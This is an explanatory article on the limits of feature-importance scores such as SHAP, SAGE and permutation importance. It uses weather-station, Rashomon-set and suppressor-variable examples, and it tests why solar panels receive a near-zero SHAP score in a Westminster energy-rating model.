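Permutation and refitting can give very different results for the weather stations. Permuting one station's readings creates days that are freezing at one station and mild at the other, so the existing model fails badly. Refitting without that station lets the model use the other instead. Covert and colleagues note that removing one feature at a time makes two perfectly correlated features both look unimportant. To test this, they retrained models on thousands of sets of pixels from images of handwritten digits. The total SAGE score of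 a set had a correlation of 0.49 with the performance of the retrained model, while the total from leave-one-out refitting had a correlation of −0.45.

Whether a measure uses outcomes matters most when the model is wrong. Suppose a rating model has picked up a chance pattern and adds 2 points to homes with even house numbers. House number has a SHAP score of 1.00, the same as loft insulation. Its permutation importance is about zero because shuffling the numbers doesn't make the predictions any worse, and its SAGE value is −1 because the model predicts worse with the column than without it.

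Unlike mean absolute SHAP, SAGE can also show that the meaning of a column has changed. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month codes by one in the test set of data from a bank's marketing campaign, the SAGE value of month fell sharply.

None of these methods gives a general test of relevance. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, a linear model had learned to add 0.36 times one feature and subtract 0.36 times its near-copy. The two terms cancelled until permutation broke the match between the features, so both appeared to matter although neither was connected with the outcome. Refitting avoids this error but can give zero importance to a relevant feature. Under squared error, a strongly relevant feature that changes only the spread of outcomes does not improve the best prediction. With cross-entropy, which scores predicted probabilities, zero importance does imply conditional independence,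 provided that the models with and without the feature are both the best possible ones.

*xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package for several of these methods, also treats each score as a measure of reliance on a feature when it is removed in one particular way, not as a general measure of dependence. Sarpong and Commey add that a global Shapley score, including SAGE, is not by itself a criterion for selecting features.

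### Models that are equally accurate

The two weather stations also show that a model's accuracy only loosely determines a feature's score. The best linear model gives each station a weight of about 5. If the supplier accepts any linear model whose error is at most 5% higher, the weight on station A can be anywhere between about −3 and 13, with the weight on station B compensating, so station A's SHAP score can be anywhere from zero to 10.4.

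Researchers call the set of all nearly optimal models the Rashomon set. Ning, Ong and colleagues (2022), in *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, proposed an early way to study SHAP-style importance across such a set. They start from the best logistic regression, randomly vary its coefficients and keep the versions whose loss is at most 5% higher. They then calculate SAGE values for about 350 of these models and pool the values as if each model were a separate study.

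One dataset had 7,214 criminal records, with six yes/no features for predicting whether a person would reoffend within two years. Race ranked second by mean absolute SHAP in the best model, but its average importance across the 350 models was slightly below zero and not statistically significant. Being aged 18 to 20, which applied to only 3% of people, ranked last in the best model but had moderate and statistically significant importance across the models. In that age group, 79% reoffended, compared with 47% of the others.

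In that comparison, Ning and colleagues replaced mean absolute SHAP with SAGE and also replaced one model with 350. Part of the rise for young people may therefore have occurred because SAGE is based on error and gives more weight to large, rare effects. Their second dataset, of 20,000 intensive-care patients, shows the variation between models more directly. Creatinine, a marker of kidney function, ranked 13th of 21 features by its average across the 350 models but was among the top seven in 19 of them.

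Newer methods can list every good model of a simple type instead of sampling them. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) used Kendall's τ to compare the feature ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from the 10,000 best. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It was 0.71 for a diabetes dataset, 0.02 for a steel annealing dataset and −0.22 for a bank customer dataset. Using the best 100 trees raised these figures to 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64.

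*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) also allows for features that nobody recorded. Its method, UNIVERSE, widens the set of acceptable models to include those that could be right if the missing feature were known. It then reports a feature's lowest and highest importance across these models, with a margin for sampling error. In tests where the true importance was known, these intervals contained it more often than the 80% target.

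Donnelly and colleagues applied their method to credit data on 10,459 people, where the strongest predictor was a risk score that banks buy from outside agencies. The best model was 71% accurate, and every nearly optimal model depended on the risk score. Once the set included models with 68% accuracy, some no longer needed it, so an unrecorded feature such as income might replace it. For a feature with a low importance score, the upper end of its importance interval is more useful than the lower end, because it shows how important the feature could be in another good model. The main limitation is computation. They used shallow trees with at most eight features, and finding every good neural network is far harder.

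### Causes with low scores and non-causes with high ones

Even the best model, with perfect records, doesn't reveal causes. The insulation example showed that a later step on the causal path can take all the credit. Ewald and colleagues built a similar chain into their simulation. A feature $X_3$ determined $X_4$ up to a small error, and the outcome was

$$Y=X_4+X_5+X_4X_5+\text{noise}.$$

Raising $X_3$ by one unit raises the outcome by one unit on average, but permutation importance missed $X_3$ in both the linear model and the random forest, presumably because the models relied on $X_4$. A model that used only $X_3$ and $X_5$ would have shown the full effect, so a model meant to show the total effect of a cause should leave out the variables that the cause affects.

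By the guide's own formulas, $X_4$ adds information beyond all the other features, although the guide lists only $X_5$ as doing so. Removing $X_4$ would triple the mean squared error, from about 0.01 to 0.03, because $X_3$ is not a perfect substitute. But removing $X_5$ would raise the error by about 2, so on a chart scaled to the longest bar, the bar for $X_4$ would be only 1% as long and could look like zero.

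A high score is also unreliable evidence that a feature causes the outcome. The heat pump tariff scored 0.92, but moving a home off the tariff would not remove its heat pump. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that treating a symptom may change a model's prediction without changing the disease.

Their main concern is suppressor variables, which improve predictions without being associated with the outcome. In their simplest example, the model is given $X_1=Y-X_2$ and $X_2$, where $X_2$ is independent of the outcome *Y*. Adding the two columns recovers *Y* exactly. Similarly, a weighbridge finds the weight of a load by subtracting the empty lorry's weight from the full lorry's weight. Suppose loads and empty lorries each weigh 8 or 12 tonnes with equal probability, independently of each other. The empty weight can't help predict the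 load on its own, but the full and empty weights both get a SHAP score of 2 tonnes.

The example also shows that changing a column is different from changing the world. Altering only the empty weight in the table changes the predicted load, but if the company buys a heavier lorry, both weights rise and the prediction stays the same.

Haufe and colleagues argue that an attribution method should give importance only to features that are associated with the outcome. They show that SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and many other methods fail this test. This is a serious failing for someone looking for risk factors or targets for treatment. For prediction, however, the empty weight should get importance, because it is strongly relevant and the model can't calculate the load without it. The test also causes a problem in the example with two coins, where neither coin is associated with the outcome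 by itself. A method that passed the test would have to give both coins zero importance, although together they cause the outcome.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using a feature's SHAP value for one row to decide which of two descriptions, such as "flat" or "rising", fits the model near that row can be no better than guessing.

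Their main theorem covers any method whose shares add up to the difference from the average prediction and which, in a model without interactions, treats each feature as if it were alone. SHAP has both properties. The theorem assumes that the feature is continuous, that some background rows lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the model could be any member of a flexible class, such as large neural networks. Under these conditions, every decision rule based only on the attribution satisfies

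$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

where sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of recognising one behaviour and specificity the guaranteed chance of recognising the other. Tossing a coin reaches the same limit.

The proof shows that any local behaviour is compatible with any SHAP value. SHAP compares a prediction with an average over distant rows, so changing a model far from a row can give that row any SHAP value without altering the model's behaviour near it. Even in a linear model, the slope can't be inferred from a SHAP value of zero. In the earlier example with 0.1 points per square metre and a mean of 90 square metres, a home of exactly 90 square metres gets a SHAP value of zero, although extending it would raise its rating.

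The theorem does not cover linear models as a class. If the user knows that the model is linear, they can calculate a feature's slope from its SHAP value in any row where the feature differs from its mean. The theorem as stated also doesn't cover yes/no columns, though Bilodeau and colleagues say a similar proof works for discrete features with more than a few values. It concerns guarantees that must hold for every model in the class, so it doesn't show that SHAP fails for most trained models.

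Their experiments give some evidence of this. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well SHAP could show whether raising a feature would raise the model's output, and whether small changes to the feature would affect the output at all. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, simple gradients (the local slope of the model) sometimes did much better.

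The theorem also doesn't cover mean absolute SHAP over many rows, so it doesn't conflict with the result of Bhattacharjee and colleagues that if this average is zero on shuffled data, the model does not depend on the feature. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a separate impossibility result, which applies to much simpler functions but requires a group of correlated features.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the output. In an example with ten features and models whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 evaluations detect more than 90% of the models that respond to a small change, with no false alarms. This test shows what the model does near one row, but not whether another model would use the feature or whether the real quantity matters.

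### When a low score is good evidence

For all these exceptions, a low score can be informative about the population as a whole. Suppose a yes/no feature is independent of the other features and of any unrecorded causes, the records are accurate and current, and a well-fitted additive model has learned the true effect β from enough cases. If *M* is the mean absolute SHAP score, removing the real feature everywhere would change the average outcome by

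$$\beta p=\frac{M}{2(1-p)}.$$

If at most half of the rows have a feature, the average effect of removing it from all of them can't exceed its score. With a score of 0.30 and a prevalence of 1%, removing every solar panel would lower the average rating by only 0.15 points. A low score is then good evidence of a small effect on the population. It isn't good evidence when nearly every row has the feature, because at 99% prevalence the same score corresponds to an average effect of about 15 points.

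The weather stations, the tariff and the chain from insulation to heat loss don't meet the independence condition. When features overlap, an analyst can remove the whole group and retrain the model, which would have revealed the 99.5-point loss from dropping both stations. Old records can also mean that a feature's score no longer reflects its present effect, as happened with the heat pump survey.

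A good fit matters for the error-based scores too. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) proves that the error in estimated refitting importance and SAGE depends mainly on how far the fitted models fall short of the best possible ones, so calculating the scores on more rows can't correct for a poor model.

Importance scores can miss real features even when a model predicts well. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, found this with synthetic data in which six features were real. They trained XGBoost on 100 resampled versions of each dataset and checked whether the six highest-scoring features were the real ones. The models separated the two outcomes almost perfectly with either 100 or 200 cases of the rarer outcome per feature. With 100 cases, SAGE almost never found all six features. With 200, it usually did, but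 mean absolute SHAP still rarely did.

Shapley effects, which divide the variance of the predictions and don't use the outcomes, did about as well as SAGE. The advantage over mean absolute SHAP may therefore come more from squaring, which favours large effects, than from checking predictions against outcomes. The study used only two such datasets for XGBoost, so 200 is not a general threshold. It is also a count of cases of the outcome per feature, however rare the feature is. With ten features, it would mean 2,000 cases, and a feature present in 1% of them would appear in only about 20.

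## The solar panel case put to the test

The Westminster model predicts a rating that assessors' software calculates from a published formula, so anyone can work out how much solar panels add to the rating and compare that with their near-zero SHAP score. This comparison is rarely possible, because a feature's true effect is usually unknown.

### The model and its low score for panels

Bai and colleagues at King's College London presented the model in May 2026. They wanted a quick way to find homes in need of insulation or new windows without sending an inspector to each one. They matched energy certificates to maps, which gave them 124,990 homes, and set aside 15% for testing.

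The model takes three kinds of input:

- nine certificate fields, including the main fuel, the floor area and the percentage of the roof that solar panels cover
- assessors' written descriptions of eight parts of the home, such as the walls, the roof and the heating
- the shape, height, footprint area and orientation of the building.

A neural network summarises each of the three kinds of input as 128 numbers. A component called a gate gives each summary a weight, which can differ from home to home. The network then combines the summaries to predict a home's energy rating and environmental impact score. On the test homes, the average error was 4.03 points for the energy rating and 4.76 points for the environmental impact score.

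Bai and colleagues calculated mean absolute SHAP values for the certificate fields. Main fuel, built form (detached, terraced and so on) and construction age had the highest values, while solar panels were close to zero for both the rating and the environmental score. The researchers attribute the low values for panels to the data and say they don't mean panels are irrelevant. They say that the solar field usually takes a few discrete levels, such as 0, 50% and 100%, and that most homes are recorded as zero, largely because certificates are slow to reflect new installations. They write that such features are therefore "effectively treated as noise".

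They are right that the low SHAP score doesn't make solar panels irrelevant. But the rating formula and local installation figures suggest that the small number of homes with panels is enough to explain the score, and that discrete levels and out-of-date records matter much less.

### What an energy certificate records

In England and Wales, an Energy Performance Certificate grades a home from A to G. Owners need one when they sell or let a home, and builders need one when they finish building a home. A certificate is valid for ten years, according to the housing department's technical notes, *Energy Performance of Buildings Certificates in England and Wales* (DLUHC, 2023). Someone who has lived in the same home since before the rules took effect may never have needed one.

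Nobody can alter the data once an assessor has lodged a certificate on the public register, according to Open Data Communities' *Guidance*. If the owner installs solar panels a month later, the register will still show no panels until someone pays for a new assessment. The register keeps earlier certificates, so a home can have several. The solar field gives the panels' area as a percentage of the total roof area, and 0% means no panels.

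### How much panels add to the rating

The rating comes from the UK's Standard Assessment Procedure (SAP, unrelated to SHAP), which estimates what a home's heating, hot water, lighting and ventilation would cost under standard conditions. The calculation assigns a value to the electricity from solar panels and deducts it from the home's energy cost, according to *Energy Performance Certificates*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (McCluskey, 2025).

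The specification for version 10.2, by BRE (2023), first converts the annual cost into an energy cost factor:

$$\text{ECF}=\frac{d\times\text{annual cost}}{\text{floor area}+45},\qquad d=0.36.$$

The cost is in pounds and the floor area in square metres. The deflator *d* keeps general fuel price inflation from changing the ratings. The rating is then

$$\text{rating}=\begin{cases}100-16.21\times\text{ECF} & \text{if ECF}<3.5,\\ 108.8-120.5\times\log_{10}(\text{ECF}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

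An ECF of 3.5 corresponds to a rating of about 43. Above that rating the formula is a straight line, so an annual saving of *C* pounds adds

$$\frac{16.21\times0.36\times C}{\text{floor area}+45}$$

points.

A two-storey house of 85 square metres with panels on 40% of its pitched roof would have about 21 square metres of panels. If the assessor doesn't know their capacity, BRE's *RdSAP10 Specification* (2025), which covers existing homes, sets it at 0.12 kilowatts per square metre, or 2.5 kilowatts for this house. Version 10.2 prices electricity used at home at 16.49p per kilowatt-hour and exported electricity at 5.59p. If the panels generate 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year and the household uses half, the saving is £221 a year and the rating rises by 9.9 points.

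The effect would be 5.0 points if the household exported all the electricity and 14.8 if it used all of it. The effect is also smaller in very inefficient homes, where the logarithmic formula applies. In a home of the same size with a rating of 15, the £221 saving would add only 5.6 points. Many certificates predate version 10.2, so 10 points is a rough figure for the whole dataset.

For the environmental score, the formula uses carbon emissions instead of cost. At version 10.2's average of 0.136 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the same panels cut emissions by 272 kilograms a year and add about 2.8 points. The actual gain would be a little smaller, because the emission factors are lower in summer, when panels generate the most electricity. Under these rules, panels should have an even lower SHAP score for the environmental prediction than for the energy rating.

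### The score a perfect model would give

Suppose 0.5% of the homes have a non-zero solar field and the model has learned the 10-point effect perfectly. The formula for yes/no features, 2β*p*(1 − *p*), then gives a mean absolute SHAP of 0.10 points.

Installation figures suggest that 0.5% is, if anything, too high. The Construction Index's *Wealth no indicator of solar uptake* reports official data for April 2013 in which Westminster ranked last of 380 areas, with four installations per 10,000 households (0.04%). A later analysis of government data, reported by SimplySwitch, put the figure at 0.2% for Westminster and two other boroughs, compared with 2.96% nationally. DJS Research's *Government survey reveals regions leading the way with solar energy powering homes* (2020) gives the same national average, so the analysis dates from about 2020.

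Solar power has grown since then. The UK government's *First regional solar breakdown as installations hit record highs* reports an 18% rise in installations in Wales over the latest 12 months. If Westminster's 0.2% had grown at that rate for six years, it would have reached about 0.54%.

The next table shows how much the score of the same 10-point effect would vary from place to place.

| Area | Households with panels | Mean absolute SHAP |
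|---|---|---|
| Westminster, 2013 | 0.04% | 0.01 |
| Westminster, about 2020 | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| Westminster, assumed above | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| London, about 2020 | 0.64% | 0.13 |
| National average, about 2020 | 2.96% | 0.57 |
| Peterborough, about 2020 | 11.1% | 1.97 |

Solar panels could have almost 50 times the SHAP importance in a model trained on Peterborough data as in one trained on Westminster data, where 0.2% of homes have them, even if both models added exactly 10 points for panels.

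Bai and colleagues identified 22,082 homes (17.7%) that needed roof insulation, and their model predicted that adding it would raise those homes' ratings by 12.01 points on average. In an additive model, a yes/no feature with that effect and prevalence would score about 3.5. That is 35 times the score of panels at 0.5% prevalence, although the effect on a single home is only 1.2 times as large.

### Why most of the zeros are probably correct

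Most homes in Westminster are flats, and a flat with another home above it has no roof of its own. When the capacity of the panels is unknown, the rules for existing homes calculate the panel area from the part of the roof through which the home loses heat, which gives an area of zero for a flat in the middle of a block.

Panels on a block of flats may also supply only its shared areas. Modern Building Services' *Solar PV cuts communal costs for Westminster housing residents* describes 114 panels on the Amberley Estate that power communal lights, lifts and door-entry systems. Such panels lower residents' service charges but don't supply electricity to individual flats, so a zero on a flat's certificate can be accurate.

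Planning policy may also limit the number of panels. In interviews for the Greater London Authority, most of the six boroughs consulted regarded all solar panels on listed buildings and in conservation areas as harmful. This finding isn't specific to Westminster, but central London has many of both.

At an installation rate of 0.2%, at least 998 of every 1,000 homes have no panels, so their zeros would be correct even if the register had missed every panel in the borough. Delay therefore can't be the main reason for the zeros unless installations have risen far above these figures.

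### Discrete levels

Recording a feature in coarse levels lowers its score only when a level combines contributions above and below the average. Panels are so rare here that almost any home with them has an above-average contribution, so recording only whether a home has panels would leave the score at about 0.10.

Rounding does even less harm in this dataset, because the software calculates the rating from the assessor's entry. If an assessor rounds a share of 40% up to 50%, the software credits the home with more electricity and the rating rises. The model then learns from the rounded share and a rating based on it. Rounding would lower the score noticeably only if assessors entered many small arrays as zero, which would make recorded panels even rarer.

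### Certificates that have gone out of date

Certificates go out of date, and the government has measured how much this affects estimates of energy use. In *EPC Accuracy Research Project*, Few, Godoy Shimizu and colleagues (2026) compared the certificates of 674 gas-heated homes with smart-meter readings from 2021. On average, the homes used 16.0% less energy than their certificates implied. The researchers then recalculated the estimates using newer assessment rules, the actual weather and occupants' habits, and any known improvements made since the assessment. This narrowed the gap to 10.9%, and accounting for the improvements produced more than half of that reduction.

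New boilers made a particularly large difference. The gap fell from 22.1% to 9.5% in homes that had replaced their boiler since the assessment, but only from 13.6% to 12.5% in the others. Few and colleagues recommend updating certificates whenever a home's efficiency changes significantly. In its response, *Government EPC Accuracy Research Highlights Opportunity to Strengthen Energy Assessment* (2026), Elmhurst Energy, a company that works with assessors, names added solar panels as one reason a certificate may no longer describe a home.

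But Few and colleagues compared old certificates with more recent energy use, whereas Bai and colleagues' model predicts the rating on the certificate. The rating and the solar field come from the same assessment, so they are equally old and the model can still learn the full 10-point effect. Delay in recording panels lowers their SHAP importance only by making them rarer in the data.

If half of the homes with panels had installed them after their last assessment, completing the records and updating the ratings would double the recorded prevalence from 0.5% to 1% and the score from 0.10 to 0.20. The bar would probably still look close to zero. The score would reach 1 only if about 5.3% of the homes, or 6,600, had panels. An installation rate of 0.2% would mean only about 250 homes.

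### Panels recorded in kilowatts

Few and colleagues found another gap in the public data, which Bai and colleagues don't mention. Assessors can enter either the share of the roof that panels cover or the panels' peak capacity in kilowatts. The public register gives only the roof share, so it doesn't accurately show how many homes have panels. Under the rules for existing homes, assessors should enter the capacity when the information is available, which is probably more common for recent installations with complete paperwork.

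Unlike delay, recording panels in kilowatts can affect the solar field without affecting the rating. A home may get its 10 points for panels but appear in the public data as having none. The outcome is then correct but the field is incomplete, as when an old survey is paired with current electricity use. If assessors entered half of the homes with panels in kilowatts and those homes appeared as zeros, the score would fall from 0.10 to 0.05. The model would still learn an effect of almost 10 points, but it would underpredict the affected homes' ratings by about that much unless other inputs indicated that they had panels.

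### Whether the network learned the effect

A low score might also mean that the model hardly uses the solar field, which would be the most literal meaning of "treated as noise". On a chart where other bars are several points long, a score of 0.10 from a fully learned effect would look almost the same as a score of zero from an ignored column.

The gate gives the certificate fields less weight on average than the written descriptions or the building's shape, which may be one reason solar panels score low. But a small weight doesn't have to mean a small effect, because later layers of the network can scale the numbers back up. The weight also applies to the certificate fields as a group, so it can't by itself explain why solar panels score so much lower than main fuel.

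The rarity of solar panels is a more plausible reason. The network has no minimum leaf size, but it learns from batches of 128 homes, and if 0.5% of homes have panels, about 53% of random batches would contain none of them. Bai and colleagues balanced the batches by efficiency band but not by solar panels. Ignoring panels would also add only about 0.5 to a mean squared error of about 33, so the measures used to decide when to stop training would barely change.

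Even so, the data contain enough information to learn the effect. If 70% of the homes were used for training, about 437 of those training homes would have panels. If the model's typical error of 5.7 points represents the remaining variation, a simple linear estimate of the effect would have a standard error of about 0.3 points. If only 0.2% of homes had panels, the standard error would still be only about 0.4 points. If the network missed a 10-point effect, its training would be the likely cause, rather than a shortage of examples.

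Even if the network learned the effect, a small background sample that happened to include no homes with panels would halve the score to 0.05.

### Checks that would separate the explanations

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main reason for the near-zero score. "About +10" refers to the energy rating and a typical array.

| Check | Panels are rare | Levels are too coarse | Certificates are old | Panels are entered in kilowatts | Network missed the effect |
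|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count homes with a non-zero field | Few, in line with installations | Many | Few, but many more installations today | Few, but many more installations at assessment | Any number |
| Average the SHAP values in those homes | About +10 | Far below +10 | About +10 | About +10 | Near 0 |
| Change the field from 0 to 40% | About +10 | Far below +10 | About +10 | About +10 | Near 0 |
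| Plant an equally rare feature worth 10 points | Scores about the same as panels | Scores much higher than panels | Scores about the same as panels | Scores about the same as panels | Scores far below the expected value |
| Keep only recent certificates | Little change | Little change | Score rises with recorded prevalence | Little change | Score stays near 0 |
| Look up the zeros in installation records | Almost all have no panels | Many have small, older arrays | Many gained panels after assessment | Many had panels at assessment | No particular pattern |

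Several explanations can be true at once. For example, panels may be rare and some of them may also be missing from the field.

**Counting and averaging** need only the existing data and SHAP values. If 0.5% of homes have panels, the test set of about 18,750 should contain roughly 94 homes with panels. A mean SHAP value near +10 in those homes would show that the network assigns panels about the right effect. The mean should be compared with the panel effect the rating formula gives for the same homes, because their floor areas and arrays may differ from those in the example.

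Bai and colleagues changed the inputs for walls, roofs and windows, then reran the model to get new ratings. Wall insulation added 4.64 points on average and new glazing added 3.07. The same procedure could test the solar field by adding panels to homes without them and removing them from homes that have them. Official rating software could then calculate the correct change for each home. The homes should have suitable roofs, because the rating rules don't credit panels added to a flat in the middle of a block.

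**Planting a feature** tests whether the network can learn an effect this rare. An analyst would pick 0.5% of the homes at random, add 10 points to their ratings, mark them in a new yes/no column and retrain the model. The new column should score about 0.10. The analyst would repeat this with several random selections, since the number of marked homes in the test set typically varies by about 10%.

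A second planted feature, also worth 10 points but present in half of the homes, should score 5.0. If the common feature reaches its expected score and the rare one doesn't, rarity is preventing the network from learning the effect. If both fall short, the network makes too little use of the certificate fields in general. Real panels may be more common on new buildings, so SHAP could attribute some of their effect to the building's age and written description. Random planting doesn't test this, but planting the feature mainly in new homes would show how much it matters.

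**Keeping only recent certificates** is easy because the register gives the date of each inspection. But these certificates come from homes that were recently built, sold or let, so they are not a random sample. Homes with two certificates allow a fairer comparison. If the solar field changed from zero to non-zero between assessments in many of these homes, delay is common. Certificates for feed-in tariff applications need separate treatment because that scheme paid households for solar electricity, so the panels may have prompted the assessment.

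**Linking the homes to installation records** would give the most direct evidence about the zeros. Bai and colleagues' data include a reference number for each property, although Open Data Communities warns that some of these numbers may be wrong. An analyst could check whether each home with a zero has panels and, if so, whether they were installed before the inspection. Homes that had panels at the inspection but show a zero should have ratings about 10 points above the model's predictions if the assessor entered the panels in kilowatts. If the owners added panels later, or the assessor missed them, the ratings should not show this gap.

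Few and colleagues have shown that a similar link is feasible for insulation and boilers. For solar panels, the analyst would also need to know whose meter the panels supply. Otherwise, one installation on an estate's roof could make the correct zeros for all the flats below look like errors.
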